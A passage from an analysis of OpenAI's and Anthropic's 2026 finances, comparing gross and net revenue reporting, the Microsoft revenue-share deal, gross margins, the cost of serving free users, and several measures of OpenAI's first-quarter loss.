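But companies often buy from businesses they own shares in, and the sale is real if they use the product and pay a normal price. SoftBank has obvious uses for OpenAI's models. Its Japanese telecoms business sells AI products to companies and launched a joint venture with OpenAI in 2025 (SoftBank, 2025). That business includes LY Corporation, a large internet company. In April, Dresser named LY among the existing customers that were doing more business with OpenAI. If SoftBank resells OpenAI's services to Japanese firms, some of the demand also comes from outside the group.

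The amounts are also too small to explain OpenAI's growth. SoftBank's payments in 2025 were under 3% of the $30 billion it invested that year. Without them, OpenAI's revenue would have been $12.2 billion, still 3.3 times the 2024 total. The worry about circular money therefore justifies discounting OpenAI's revenue by a few percent at most, and by less if SoftBank paid the same prices as other customers. OpenAI's registration statement should help settle this, because US rules require companies to disclose large dealings with major shareholders.

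### How the mix changed by the third quarter

In the first quarter, consumers still brought in most of OpenAI's revenue. By mid-August, Friar had told shareholders that enterprise revenue had overtaken consumer revenue, months earlier than the company had forecast. In November she said that enterprise revenue had doubled from the second quarter to the third, that consumer revenue had risen by 20%, and that each now made up half of the total. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said enterprise made up more than half.

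These statements are slightly inconsistent. If enterprise revenue exactly doubled and consumer revenue rose by exactly 20%, enterprise was only about 37% of the second quarter's $6.7 billion, a smaller share than OpenAI claimed in March. Enterprise revenue is then unlikely to have passed consumer revenue by mid-August. "Doubled" was probably an overstatement. If enterprise revenue grew by about 86%, it went from 44% of revenue in the second quarter to 55% in the third, which is consistent with Brockman's statement and close to Friar's.

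| | First quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise revenue (estimated) | $2.3bn to $2.6bn | $5bn to $5.5bn |
| Consumer revenue (estimated) | $3.1bn to $3.4bn | $4.5bn to $5bn |
| Weekly users | 905 million | about 1.2 billion |
| Paying customers | 55 million | about 100 million |
| Share of weekly users who pay | about 6% | 8.5% |

*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Mills, 2026) reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI added more consumer revenue in the third quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025. This is probably wrong, because a 20% rise in consumer revenue is less than $1 billion a quarter. OpenAI's total quarterly revenue rose by more than $3 billion during 2025, and consumers were most of the business. The article also put annualised revenue at almost $70 billion in late September, but OpenAI later told investors that it was about $50 billion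 at that time.

OpenAI's leaders credited the summer's growth to the GPT-5.6 models, Codex and ChatGPT Work, an agent for office work, according to Quartz (2026). The company also cut the prices of its newest models while some of Anthropic's customers were unhappy with what they were paying. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, told staff that heavy users of Claude Code had "ended up with a very high bill" and started looking elsewhere. Taylor was not a neutral observer, but 金融界 also cites outside data, from the Journal's report, showing that OpenAI had won customers partly because companies wanted something cheaper than Claude. Much of this new business came from models that did not exist in the first quarter.

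The number of paying consumers rose by about 80% between March and September, while consumer revenue rose by a little under 50%, so revenue per paying consumer fell by about a fifth. Part of the drop is because people who subscribed in September paid for only one month of the quarter. The rest probably reflects cheaper plans, so Zitron's suspicion about Go fits the third quarter better than the first.

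## Counting sales made through partners, and the comparison with Anthropic

Many companies buy AI models through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft because they already rent computing there. The provider bills the customer, keeps a cut and passes on the rest. Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue, while for some of these sales OpenAI counts only the share it receives. The Information was therefore comparing two slightly different measures when it reported in May that OpenAI's first-quarter revenue was nearly $1 billion higher than Anthropic's.

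### One sale, two revenue figures

Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains the difference between gross and net reporting with an example from Francine McKenna, an accounting professor. A customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service. An AI company that uses gross reporting records $100 of revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense, while one that uses net reporting records only the share it keeps.

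Suppose the provider keeps $16, which is about what Anthropic's partners keep, and the computing costs the AI company $40 (an invented figure):

| | Gross reporting | Net reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $84 |
| Provider's cut, booked as an expense | $16 | none |
| Computing | $40 | $40 |
| Left over | $44 | $44 |

The company has $44 left either way, so gross reporting can't turn a loss into a profit. But it raises reported revenue, so an investor who values the company at a fixed multiple of revenue would value it 19% higher.

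Under GAAP, the method a company must use depends on who controls the service before the customer gets it. The business in control is the "principal" and records the full price, while a business that only arranges the sale is an "agent" and records its fee. Signs of control include being mainly responsible for delivering the service, setting the price, and bearing the loss if nobody buys. A travel website that takes $100 for a hotel room and passes $85 to the hotel is normally an agent with $15 of revenue. If the website had bought the room in advance and would bear the loss if nobody booked it, it would be a principal with $100 of revenue.

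AI sales are harder to classify because the AI company builds the model, but the cloud provider often runs it, bills for it and deals with the customer. If the provider is the principal, the AI company is in effect its supplier and counts only what the provider pays it as revenue. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), McKenna said that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the SEC. According to Mills, both OpenAI and Anthropic comply with GAAP.

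### Which sales are affected

The choice of method affects nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. 龙 reports in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese account of Reuters' reporting on the prospectus, that sales through Amazon and Google came to about $2.16 billion in 2025, or 47% of revenue, up from 11% in 2023. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid the two providers about $351 million for these sales, or 16 cents per dollar. Anthropic books the payments under sales, marketing and partner costs.

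The share has since changed little. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) cites 44% from the amended filing, which also covers sales through Microsoft. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it earns through each provider or how much it pays each one. The 16 cents is therefore an average, and the terms could differ a lot between Amazon and Google.

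Anthropic says it is the principal in sales made through partners because it sets the price and delivers the service. It also contracts directly with at least some of these customers. But Amazon and Google collect the money, and at the end of 2025 they were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic.

OpenAI's main sales partner has been Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models to its Azure cloud customers. Microsoft has a licence to the models and had the exclusive right to resell them until April 2026. That makes Microsoft look much more like a principal than Amazon does when it sells Claude, so OpenAI may report these sales net because its contract requires it rather than because it is more cautious than Anthropic.

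OpenAI reports most of its other revenue in full because ChatGPT subscriptions and direct API purchases involve no reseller.

Sales through Amazon are a newer and less clear case. OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, called demand from the Amazon partnership "frankly staggering" in an April memo, according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). The companies announced the partnership only in February, so it can't have added much to first-quarter revenue.

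### What Microsoft and OpenAI pay each other

For most of their partnership, Microsoft paid OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products on Azure, and OpenAI paid Microsoft a share of its own revenue.

OpenAI (2026) said that, under an agreement announced on 27 April 2026, Microsoft would no longer pay it a revenue share. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, but the total is now capped. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models in return for keeping all the revenue from its sales of them on Azure, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud provider.

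OpenAI's announcement gives neither the percentage nor the cap. index.vn, a little-known site, puts the percentage at 20%. If OpenAI owed that share of all its revenue, the first-quarter payment was about $1.1 billion. Because OpenAI itself sells ChatGPT, the payment should count as a cost and not reduce its reported revenue.

The $303 million that Microsoft paid OpenAI in 2025 was probably OpenAI's share of revenue from Azure sales. Microsoft owed OpenAI a revenue share that year, and no other large payment from Microsoft is known. Zitron, who found the payment in the audited accounts, does not say what it was for, and some of it could have been for products that Microsoft bought for its own use. If the payment was the revenue share, most of the money came from Azure customers rather than from an investor supporting OpenAI by buying its products.

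Neither company has published the rate Microsoft paid. If it was also 20%, Microsoft sold about $1.5 billion of OpenAI's products in 2025. OpenAI recorded $303 million of that as revenue, while a company using gross reporting would have recorded the full $1.5 billion.

### Two different $70 billion figures

The difference in methods led to a $20 billion correction in autumn 2026. On 29 September, Mills reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was almost $70 billion. On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that it was approaching $50 billion at the end of September. Mills published a correction the same day, explaining that the higher figure came from an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue because investors wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic.

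The press disagreed about who had produced the $70 billion figure. Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated it to investors at a separate event, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*. Dina collected the other accounts. The Financial Times attributed the figure to OpenAI's investors, and a source told CNN that it had not come from the company. The Information traced it to one unnamed investor, who estimated it after Friar said that annualised revenue had grown 70% from the end of June to the end of September.

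The Information's version suggests that part of the $20 billion may have been a mistake. The press had reported annualised revenue of just over $40 billion in mid-August, and adding 70% to $40 billion gives $68 billion, or "almost $70 billion". But Friar measured the 70% from the end of June, when annualised revenue must have been about $29 billion if it reached $50 billion three months later. An investor who added 70% to the August figure would have counted the growth of July and early August twice. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the numbers well.

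Grossing up alone is unlikely to account for $20 billion a year. If OpenAI's partners kept 16% of each sale, as Anthropic's do, they would have to sell $125 billion of its products a year. The only other way to reach that $20 billion is to add all of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models, on which OpenAI has earned nothing since April. Those sales would have to have grown from perhaps $1.5 billion in 2025 to about $20 billion a year, which is possible in this industry but would be remarkable.

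A person with knowledge of the August figure told The Information that it included the Azure revenue share, which OpenAI had stopped receiving around April. The effect was probably minor. If annualised revenue grew steadily from $29 billion to $50 billion over the quarter, it was already about $38 billion in mid-August.

The other $70 billion figure is a forecast. On 9 October, a day after the correction, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected annualised revenue to reach or exceed $70 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI gave investors this forecast in funding talks, and people familiar with the matter said most of the growth would come from businesses. Annualised revenue would have to grow by 40% in three months to rise from $50 billion to $70 billion.

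### OpenAI's lead in the first quarter

Anthropic's first-quarter revenue is now public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives $4.731 billion for the first quarter and $11.555 billion for the second. Working back from third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, using growth of about 47% in that quarter and 144% in the second, gives the same first-quarter figure.

OpenAI's reported revenue of $5.7 billion was therefore $970 million higher, give or take $50 million for rounding.

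If Anthropic used net reporting, as OpenAI does, its revenue would fall by 7% to 8%, assuming partners still made 44% to 47% of its sales and kept 16 cents of each dollar from those sales. That would take about $350 million off its first-quarter revenue and increase OpenAI's lead to about $1.3 billion.

The alternative is to report OpenAI's revenue gross. Microsoft was still paying OpenAI a share of Azure sales throughout the first quarter, so OpenAI's revenue already included part of those sales. Assuming again that the $303 million was a 20% share, gross reporting would add about $300 million to the quarter if Azure sales stayed at their 2025 average, or about $530 million if they grew as fast as OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI's lead would then be between $1.3 billion and $1.5 billion.

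The September figures are a poor guide to what OpenAI's first-quarter revenue would have been under Anthropic's method. If $50 billion under OpenAI's method was $70 billion under Anthropic's, the ratio is 1.4, which would raise OpenAI's first quarter to $8 billion. But the $70 billion is itself doubtful. The Microsoft agreement also changed between March and September, so OpenAI's revenue in September no longer included any of the value of Azure sales. By September, OpenAI was also selling much more to businesses, which are the customers who buy through cloud providers. And the ratio would add $2.3 billion in three months, more than the $1.5 billion of OpenAI products that Microsoft may have sold in all of 2025.

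Subtracting the share of revenue that each company owes its partners narrows OpenAI's lead. If OpenAI owed Microsoft 20% of all its revenue, it kept about $4.6 billion of its $5.7 billion, while Anthropic kept about $4.4 billion, a difference of roughly $200 million. No accounting rule calls for this calculation, because OpenAI owes Microsoft a share even of ChatGPT subscriptions that Microsoft had no part in selling. Still, OpenAI doesn't keep that money, which matters to anyone who objects to Anthropic counting its partners' cut as revenue.

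### OpenAI's complaint about Anthropic's accounting

Anthropic was already earning more than OpenAI when The Information reported OpenAI's first-quarter lead in May. In early April, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, while OpenAI's was around $24 billion, according to Gizmodo.

Dresser disputed the comparison in her April memo to staff, which The Verge obtained. She argued that Anthropic was overstating its annualised revenue by about $8 billion, partly by "grossing up" its revenue-sharing deals with Google and Amazon. Without that $8 billion, Anthropic's figure would have been $22 billion, just behind OpenAI's. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* observed that annualised revenue is easy to dispute in this way because private companies reveal little about how they calculate it.

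Anthropic's filing suggests that $8 billion was far too high. With 47% of sales going through partners, those partners would have to keep 57 cents of every dollar they sell for net reporting to cut $30 billion to $22 billion. Reuters estimates that they keep 16 cents. At that rate the adjustment is a little over $2 billion, which leaves Anthropic at almost $28 billion, still well ahead of OpenAI. Some of the $8 billion may have come from Dresser's other objections to Anthropic's figure. She also wrote the memo months before the filing became public and may have had to guess at the terms.

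OpenAI later made a vaguer and more defensible version of the claim. Reuters reported in June that OpenAI had told investors and staff that Anthropic's method inflated its revenue by billions of dollars. That is about right for annualised revenue, but not for 2025 as a whole, when the partners' cut was only $351 million. Anthropic replied that it follows established accounting standards and reports gross revenue because it is the principal in these sales. If it is the principal, "inflated" is an unfair description.

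If OpenAI gave investors the $70 billion figure in September, as Reuters reported, it used the method that Dresser had criticised in April.

Axios notes that the SEC's correspondence with Anthropic about the filing will become public and should include the company's justification. Outsiders should then be able to judge it. The filing confirms that Anthropic records cloud marketplace sales gross, according to *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

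### How Anthropic moved ahead

OpenAI had been far ahead a year earlier. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2025 was $787 million, about a third of OpenAI's, and its revenue for the whole year was $4.585 billion, against OpenAI's $13.07 billion. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose 144% from the previous quarter while OpenAI's rose 18%, which put Anthropic ahead for the first time, by $4.9 billion.

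Net reporting would remove only part of that gap. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that switching would cut the company's revenue by 6% to 10%, a range that includes the 7% to 8% calculated from the filing.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic, as reported | Anthropic, net (estimated) | Who leads on estimated net figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | $5.7bn | $4.7bn | $4.3bn to $4.4bn | OpenAI, by $1.3bn to $1.4bn |
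| Q2 2026 | $6.7bn | $11.6bn | $10.4bn to $10.9bn | Anthropic, by $3.7bn to $4.2bn |
| Q3 2026 | $10bn | $17bn | $15.3bn to $15.9bn | Anthropic, by $5.3bn to $5.9bn |

The accounting method therefore explains between a seventh and a quarter of Anthropic's lead in the second and third quarters. The rest is real.

Converting OpenAI to gross reporting could close more of the gap, because Microsoft now keeps everything it earns from selling OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's partners keep only 16 cents per dollar. But even the doubtful September ratio of 1.4 would raise OpenAI's revenue to only $9.4 billion in the second quarter and $14 billion in the third, both well below Anthropic's. Gross figures better show how much customers spend on each company's models, but net figures are more useful for judging whether a company can pay its bills, since OpenAI can't spend money that Microsoft keeps.

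The new Microsoft agreement also explains little of OpenAI's weak second quarter. Losing the Azure payments from late April would have cost OpenAI roughly $50 million if they had been running at their 2025 average, or $90 million if they had stayed at the same share of revenue as in 2025. Adding that back would raise OpenAI's growth for the quarter from 18% to at most 19%.

In the third quarter, the two companies' revenue grew at about the same rate, 47% for Anthropic and almost 50% for OpenAI. The Straits Times correctly described OpenAI's growth as speeding up while Anthropic's slowed, but OpenAI's revenue rose only from 58% of Anthropic's the quarter before to 59%. The dollar gap widened because Anthropic added $5.4 billion of quarterly revenue and OpenAI added $3.3 billion.

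Anthropic's lead may be less secure than its size suggests. Most of its large customers are free to leave, and two unnamed customers each provided 12% of its revenue in 2025.

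## What it costs to serve customers

Cost of revenue is the direct cost of delivering what a company sold. For OpenAI this is mostly inference, plus smaller items such as customer support and card fees. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting that cost. *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*, a Chinese account of the shareholder documents by 龙, puts OpenAI's first-quarter cost of revenue at $3.5 billion. That left about $2.2 billion of the $5.7 billion, a gross margin of 39%, toward all other expenses, which included $8.6 billion for research and development.

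Ordinary software companies keep far more of their revenue than OpenAI does after paying to serve customers. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, puts the typical software gross margin at 60% to 80%. Once a firm has written an accounting program, serving another customer costs very little, but an AI company pays for inference on every request, according to the trade site VKTR.

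Suppose an accounting program and a chatbot each cost $20 a month, and their customers start using them twice as much. The accounting software company might spend $4 a month to serve each customer before the increase and barely more afterwards. If the chatbot company spends $12, about OpenAI's average for $20 of revenue, its cost doubles to $24 and it loses $4 a month on each subscriber.

### Whether the margin went up

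The Decoder reported that OpenAI's gross margin rose from 33% to 39%, without giving the period of the lower figure. 龙 gives it as the first quarter of 2025, which is plausible because the same report compared revenue, cash burn and stock pay with a year earlier. But The Information had also reported a 33% gross margin for the whole of 2025, so someone could easily have confused the two periods. That full-year margin was down from 40% in 2024 and below OpenAI's forecast of 46%.

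The audited accounts that Zitron obtained show a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, a gross margin of about 43%. Zitron's *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew* quotes The Information's figures for the first half of that year, when cost of revenue was just over $2.5 billion on revenue of $4.3 billion.

| Period | Cost of revenue | Gross margin based on that cost | Gross margin in The Information's reports |
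|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.65bn | 28% | 40% |
| First half of 2025 | just over $2.5bn | about 42% | not known |
| All of 2025 | $7.5bn | 43% | 33% |
| Q1 2026 | $3.5bn | 39% | 39% |

The margin therefore rose by 14 percentage points in 2025 on the audited figures and fell by seven on the others.

The 39% probably follows the audited method. In 2025, marketing and administration together cost $7.3 billion, or 56% of revenue. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI's running costs were about $15 billion. Research and cost of revenue accounted for $12.1 billion, leaving $2.9 billion, or 51% of revenue, for marketing and administration. If OpenAI had moved a large cost such as free users' computing from marketing into cost of revenue, that share should have dropped much further. This is a rough test, because a jump in ordinary advertising spending could have hidden such a move.

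If the method is the same, the 33% must be the margin for the year-earlier quarter, as 龙 wrote, because the full-year margin was 43%. A 33% margin in the first quarter of 2025 would mean about $1.3 billion of costs, leaving about $1.2 billion for the second quarter, when revenue was about $2.4 billion. Oddly, the margin would then have risen to about 48% in the second quarter and fallen to 43% in the second half of the year. That could happen if OpenAI had rented computing capacity early and then filled it with paying customers.

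So the margin was probably higher than a year earlier but lower than the average for 2025. The press reported only the improvement.

### Two margins for the same year

A 33% margin on 2025 revenue implies costs of about $8.8 billion, $1.3 billion more than the audited accounts show. Both figures cover the full year, so timing can't explain the gap. The Decoder calls the 33% an "adjusted" gross margin, which means OpenAI added something or left something out.

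The cost of serving free users most likely explains the difference. Sevilla and colleagues cite reporting that OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, about $4.5 billion of it on paying users. The remaining $4 billion or so went on free users. They suggest that OpenAI books the spending on free users under sales and marketing, because the free version of ChatGPT is its main way of advertising the paid one.

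They inferred this from two conflicting press figures for 2024. One put sales and marketing at $300 million, while a later report implied more than $1 billion. The audited accounts have since confirmed the higher figure, at $1.11 billion, and show a rise to $5.73 billion in 2025. Advertising and salespeople alone are unlikely to explain a fivefold increase.

But taking $4 billion out of cost of revenue should lower it by $4 billion, and the gap is only $1.3 billion. The audited figure must therefore include about $2.7 billion of other costs that the adjusted one leaves out. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue is about the right size. At 20% of all revenue, it would have been about $2.6 billion in 2025. Sevilla and colleagues exclude it from their own estimate, though they note that it would normally count as a cost of revenue under GAAP. Adding it to the $4.5 billion for paying users gives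 $7.1 billion, which leaves $400 million of the audited figure for support, card fees and other costs.

If this explanation is right, the 33% includes free users but not Microsoft's share, and the 43% does the reverse. Nearly a third of the first quarter's $3.5 billion would then be Microsoft's share, and most of the rest would be inference.

The numbers fit well for 2025, but the same method gives a cost of revenue of about $2.2 billion for 2024, when the audited figure was $2.65 billion. The size of Microsoft's share is also somewhat uncertain. The Decoder described leaked payments that imply Microsoft received about $870 million in the first nine months of 2025, while 20% of OpenAI's revenue in that period would have been nearly $1.6 billion. The leaked figure excludes what Microsoft sent back, but that was at most $303 million for the whole year, too little to explain the difference.

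### Where Microsoft's bill went

Microsoft supplied much of OpenAI's computing in 2025 and accounted for half of its costs. The audited accounts show how OpenAI divided Microsoft's charges:

| 2025 | OpenAI's total cost | Charged by Microsoft | Microsoft's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $19.18bn | $10.59bn | 55% |
| Cost of revenue | $7.5bn | $6.05bn | 81% |
| Sales and marketing | $5.73bn | $0.53bn | 9% |
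| General and administrative | $1.57bn | $0.04bn | 3% |
| Total | $34bn | $17.2bn | 51% |

More than 60% of the Microsoft bill went to research, which Zitron thinks was most likely the cost of training models. That is probably right if "training" includes the experiments and failed attempts that come before a finished model. The $6.05 billion in cost of revenue may include Microsoft's revenue share as well as computing.

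The $530 million in sales and marketing is a problem for the theory about free users. If serving them cost $4 billion and OpenAI booked all of it as marketing, other suppliers must have provided at least $3.5 billion of the computing. OpenAI did rent from other companies in 2025, but it would have had to serve most paying customers on Microsoft's machines and most free users elsewhere, which would be strange. OpenAI may instead have booked some free use as research, or free users may have cost less than $4 billion.

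An older leak doesn't fit the audited accounts either. *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share*, which Zitron published in November 2025, put OpenAI's spending on Azure inference at $8.67 billion for the first nine months of the year. In the audited accounts, Microsoft's charges for cost of revenue and marketing were only $6.57 billion for all twelve months. Late payment can't explain the difference, because Zitron says each cost is recorded in the quarter in which OpenAI incurred it.

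If the leak was accurate, at least $2.1 billion of that inference spending must therefore be counted under research. This is plausible because researchers also run finished models, for example to test them or to generate practice problems for the next one. Including this research use makes the leaked figure a poor measure of what it costs to serve customers. The audited accounts also make it look unlikely that inference was using up OpenAI's revenue, a possibility The Decoder had raised based on the leak.

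How OpenAI divides the cost of free users among these lines remains unexplained. The notes to its accounts should say, once it publishes them.

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft have kept growing. Zitron, in *Microsoft Disclosures Suggest OpenAI Sales Account For Around 70%*, puts them at $24.1 billion for computing and revenue share in Microsoft's financial year to June 2026.

### Moving a cost changes the margin but not the loss

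Suppose all $4 billion of free use was in marketing in 2025, and OpenAI moved it to cost of revenue:

| 2025 | Free users in marketing | Free users in cost of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $13.07bn | $13.07bn |
| Cost of revenue | $7.5bn | $11.5bn |
| Gross margin | 43% | 12% |
| Sales and marketing | $5.73bn | $1.73bn |
| Research and administration | $20.75bn | $20.75bn |
| Operating loss | $20.9bn | $20.9bn |

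The gross margin falls by 31 percentage points, but OpenAI has spent the same money and lost the same amount.

OpenAI also uses a measure it calls compute margin, which looks much better than either column. Fortune (2025) describes it as the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users. If that cost was $4.5 billion in 2025, the compute margin was about 66%. PYMNTS's *OpenAI ‘Compute Margin’ Doubles Over Nearly Two Years* reported in December 2025 that the margin had improved. The measure helps in judging whether subscriptions and API prices cover the cost of computing for paying users, but it leaves out roughly half of the inference bill.

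One could reasonably count free use as marketing, since it is a way to win subscribers and OpenAI could tighten the limits on free accounts if it needed the money. But most of the 94% of users who pay nothing may never subscribe.

Advertising weakens the case further, because advertisers pay to reach free users, which makes the computing that keeps those users on ChatGPT part of the cost of delivering advertisements. ChatGPT had about 850 million free users at the end of 2025, so the 2025 cost of $4 billion works out at roughly $5 per user, compared with less than $2 a year per user from advertising before the 2026 holidays. Sevilla and colleagues report that OpenAI expects up to $15 per user by 2030, which would easily cover the 2025 cost.

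### What pushes the margin up or down

The cost of an answer depends heavily on how busy the chips are. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's internal numbers from memory. That takes about as long for one user as for many, so companies process requests in batches and use each read for the whole batch. PitchBook, a financial data firm, concludes that utilisation, the share of capacity in use, determines the real cost.

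If a server rents for $100 an hour and can generate 40 million tokens in that time, a million tokens cost $2.50 at full capacity and $5 at half capacity. If the company charges $6 per million, its margin is 58% at full capacity and 17% at half capacity.

The Next Web wrote that inference gets more expensive to deliver as more people use it. The total cost does rise, but the cost per answer should normally fall because busier machines run fuller batches, unless the company runs out of machines. OpenAI's inference costs quadrupled in 2025, according to The Decoder, partly because demand exceeded its forecasts and it had to buy expensive capacity at short notice. A company that rents too much capacity in advance risks paying for idle machines, as Kahn warned about Anthropic.

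Better software and chips also lower the cost per token. Sevilla and colleagues think running a given model could become many times cheaper each year. But customers move to newer models that write more tokens per answer, and agents increase the number further because a single request can lead to dozens of rounds of reading files, writing code and fixing errors.

Agents are most expensive for OpenAI when the customer pays a flat fee. An API customer whose agent uses ten times as many tokens pays ten times as much, but a ChatGPT Plus subscriber pays $20 a month for any amount of use within the plan's limit. If answering a subscriber's questions costs OpenAI $5 a month and their use of Codex adds $20 in computing costs, OpenAI goes from making $15 a month to losing $5. The growth of Codex in the first quarter may be one reason the margin was below its 2025 average.

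Price cuts hurt OpenAI's gross margin more than its revenue. Of every $100 it took in during the first quarter, about $61 went on direct costs. If it had charged a quarter less for everything and those costs had stayed the same, it would have taken in $75 and kept $14 instead of $39, a margin of 19%. Usage would then have had to nearly triple for OpenAI to make the same gross profit. The summer's price cuts were narrower, applying to new models and not to every subscription, and they may have reflected lower costs. PitchBook notes that outsiders cannot tell from a price list whether a model costs less to run or is being subsidised.

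OpenAI's payments to Microsoft will fall once they reach their cap, even without any technical progress. If OpenAI counts those payments in cost of revenue, its gross margin should then rise by as much as 20 percentage points.

### Estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic

Sevilla and colleagues also estimated the gross margin on OpenAI's products from August to December 2025, the four months when GPT-5 was its leading model. They compared about $4 billion of inference spending with $6 billion of revenue and got a margin of around 30%, with a likely range of 25% to 45%. This doesn't independently confirm the 33%, because they used that figure to estimate the inference bill. Epoch AI discloses that it has commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. Leaked audited accounts later showed that their separate estimate of OpenAI's research spending in 2025, $15 billion, was more than $4 billion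 too low.

Anthropic's gross margin started lower than OpenAI's. It was minus 94% in 2024, meaning Anthropic spent $1.94 to deliver each dollar of sales, and in December 2025 the company expected 40% for that year, according to The Information. PitchBook used data on Anthropic's computing to estimate a margin of about 44% for the second quarter of 2026.

That estimate now looks low. Anthropic spent 48 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing in the quarter, according to figures collected by Sacra. This includes training, which doesn't count towards cost of revenue. Even if all of it had been inference, 52 cents would have remained, so the gross margin was above 44% unless Anthropic had other large direct costs.

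Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing in the third quarter. It attributed this mainly to $5 billion of higher-cost short-term computing, the same problem OpenAI had in 2025. Palazzolo draws a much higher margin, 85%, from Anthropic's prospectus in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. That is possible if most of Anthropic's computing goes into training, but the figure may be closer to OpenAI's compute margin than to OpenAI's 39% margin.

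OpenAI expects its gross margin to reach between 52% and 67% in the coming years, according to The Decoder. Sacra reports projected inference costs of $14.1 billion for 2026, which would leave 53% of OpenAI's $30 billion revenue target. The first quarter's gross margin of 39% was well below that, although the two figures may count free users and Microsoft's share differently.

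## Four ways to measure the quarter's loss

OpenAI had about $2.2 billion of its first-quarter revenue left after paying to serve its customers, and its other expenses, including research and marketing, came to far more than that. The press reported the loss in four ways: a cash burn of $3.7 billion, an adjusted operating margin of minus 122%, an operating loss of $9.3 billion and a net loss of $21.3 billion.

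Cash burn is how much more cash the business paid out than it took in, before new funding. The operating loss is all running costs, including research, marketing and staff, minus revenue. The adjusted operating margin leaves out some of those costs, mainly stock-based compensation (staff pay in shares), and gives the result as a percentage of revenue. The net loss starts with the operating loss and also counts interest and changes in the paper value of investors' rights.

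Most of the figures below come from The Decoder's summary of the shareholder documents:

| | First quarter of 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cash burn | $3.7bn | reported |
| Plus timing differences and costs OpenAI did not pay in cash | about $3.25bn | calculated |
| Adjusted operating loss | $6.95bn | 122% of $5.7bn |
| Plus stock-based compensation | $2.3bn | reported |
| Operating loss | $9.3bn | reported |
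| Plus revaluation of investors' rights | $12.4bn | reported |
| Minus other items, probably interest income | about $0.4bn | calculated |
| Net loss | $21.3bn | reported |

Stock pay accounts for almost the whole difference between the adjusted loss and the operating loss. Allowing for rounding, OpenAI can't have left more than about $200 million of other costs out of the adjusted loss. In May, Zitron could not tell whether the minus 122% margin included the cost of training models. It must, because research cost $8.6 billion in the quarter, and leaving out even half of that would have made the difference between the two losses much larger.

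The same calculation works for the third quarter. 金融界 gives an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion and stock pay of $2.6 billion, which add up to $13.5 billion. According to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, the Financial Times reported an operating loss of the same amount.

### What a margin of minus 122% means

OpenAI lost $1.22 for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter, so it spent $2.22, or $2.63 with stock pay included. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected to spend $1.69 per dollar of revenue in 2025. The $1.69 is comparable to the first quarter's spending, and comparing it with the $1.22 loss would wrongly suggest that the company had become more efficient.

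Even comparing $1.69 with $2.22 is probably unfair. Fortune based the $1.69 on expected spending of $22 billion, but the audited accounts show $34 billion, or $2.60 per dollar of revenue. The forecast probably left out large non-cash costs. With all costs included, OpenAI spent about as much per dollar of revenue in early 2026 as in 2025.

OpenAI lost $1.22 for every dollar it earned. Its cash burn was 65 cents per dollar, as Munene calculated in *OpenAI First-Quarter Cash Burn Reaches $3.7 Billion Ahead of Planned US IPO*. In its headline on the May report, The Decoder described the $1.22 loss as money OpenAI "burned through".

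The adjusted margin is useful for tracking one company from quarter to quarter, provided the company excludes the same items each time. It is less useful for judging whether a company makes money, because the company chooses what to exclude. Anthropic had an adjusted operating margin of 15% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina, or an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion. Under GAAP, it had an operating loss of $567 million.

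### Whether staff pay in shares is a real cost

OpenAI's stock-based compensation was 40% of its revenue in the first quarter. In the first half of 2025, according to Zitron, it was $2.5 billion, or 58% of revenue.

The argument for leaving stock compensation out of the loss is that OpenAI pays it in shares rather than cash, so it can't make the company miss a payment. But employees accept those shares in place of salary. If OpenAI stopped granting them, it would have to pay more cash or lose people to rivals.

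Until then, the other shareholders bear the cost. If a company with 1,000 shares issues 20 more to its staff, the original owners are left with 98% of it. At the $852 billion valuation from March, $2.3 billion is about 0.3% of OpenAI, given to staff in three months. The true share was probably somewhat larger, because under GAAP companies generally value an award at the share price on the grant date, and OpenAI's value has risen a lot since it made many of those grants.

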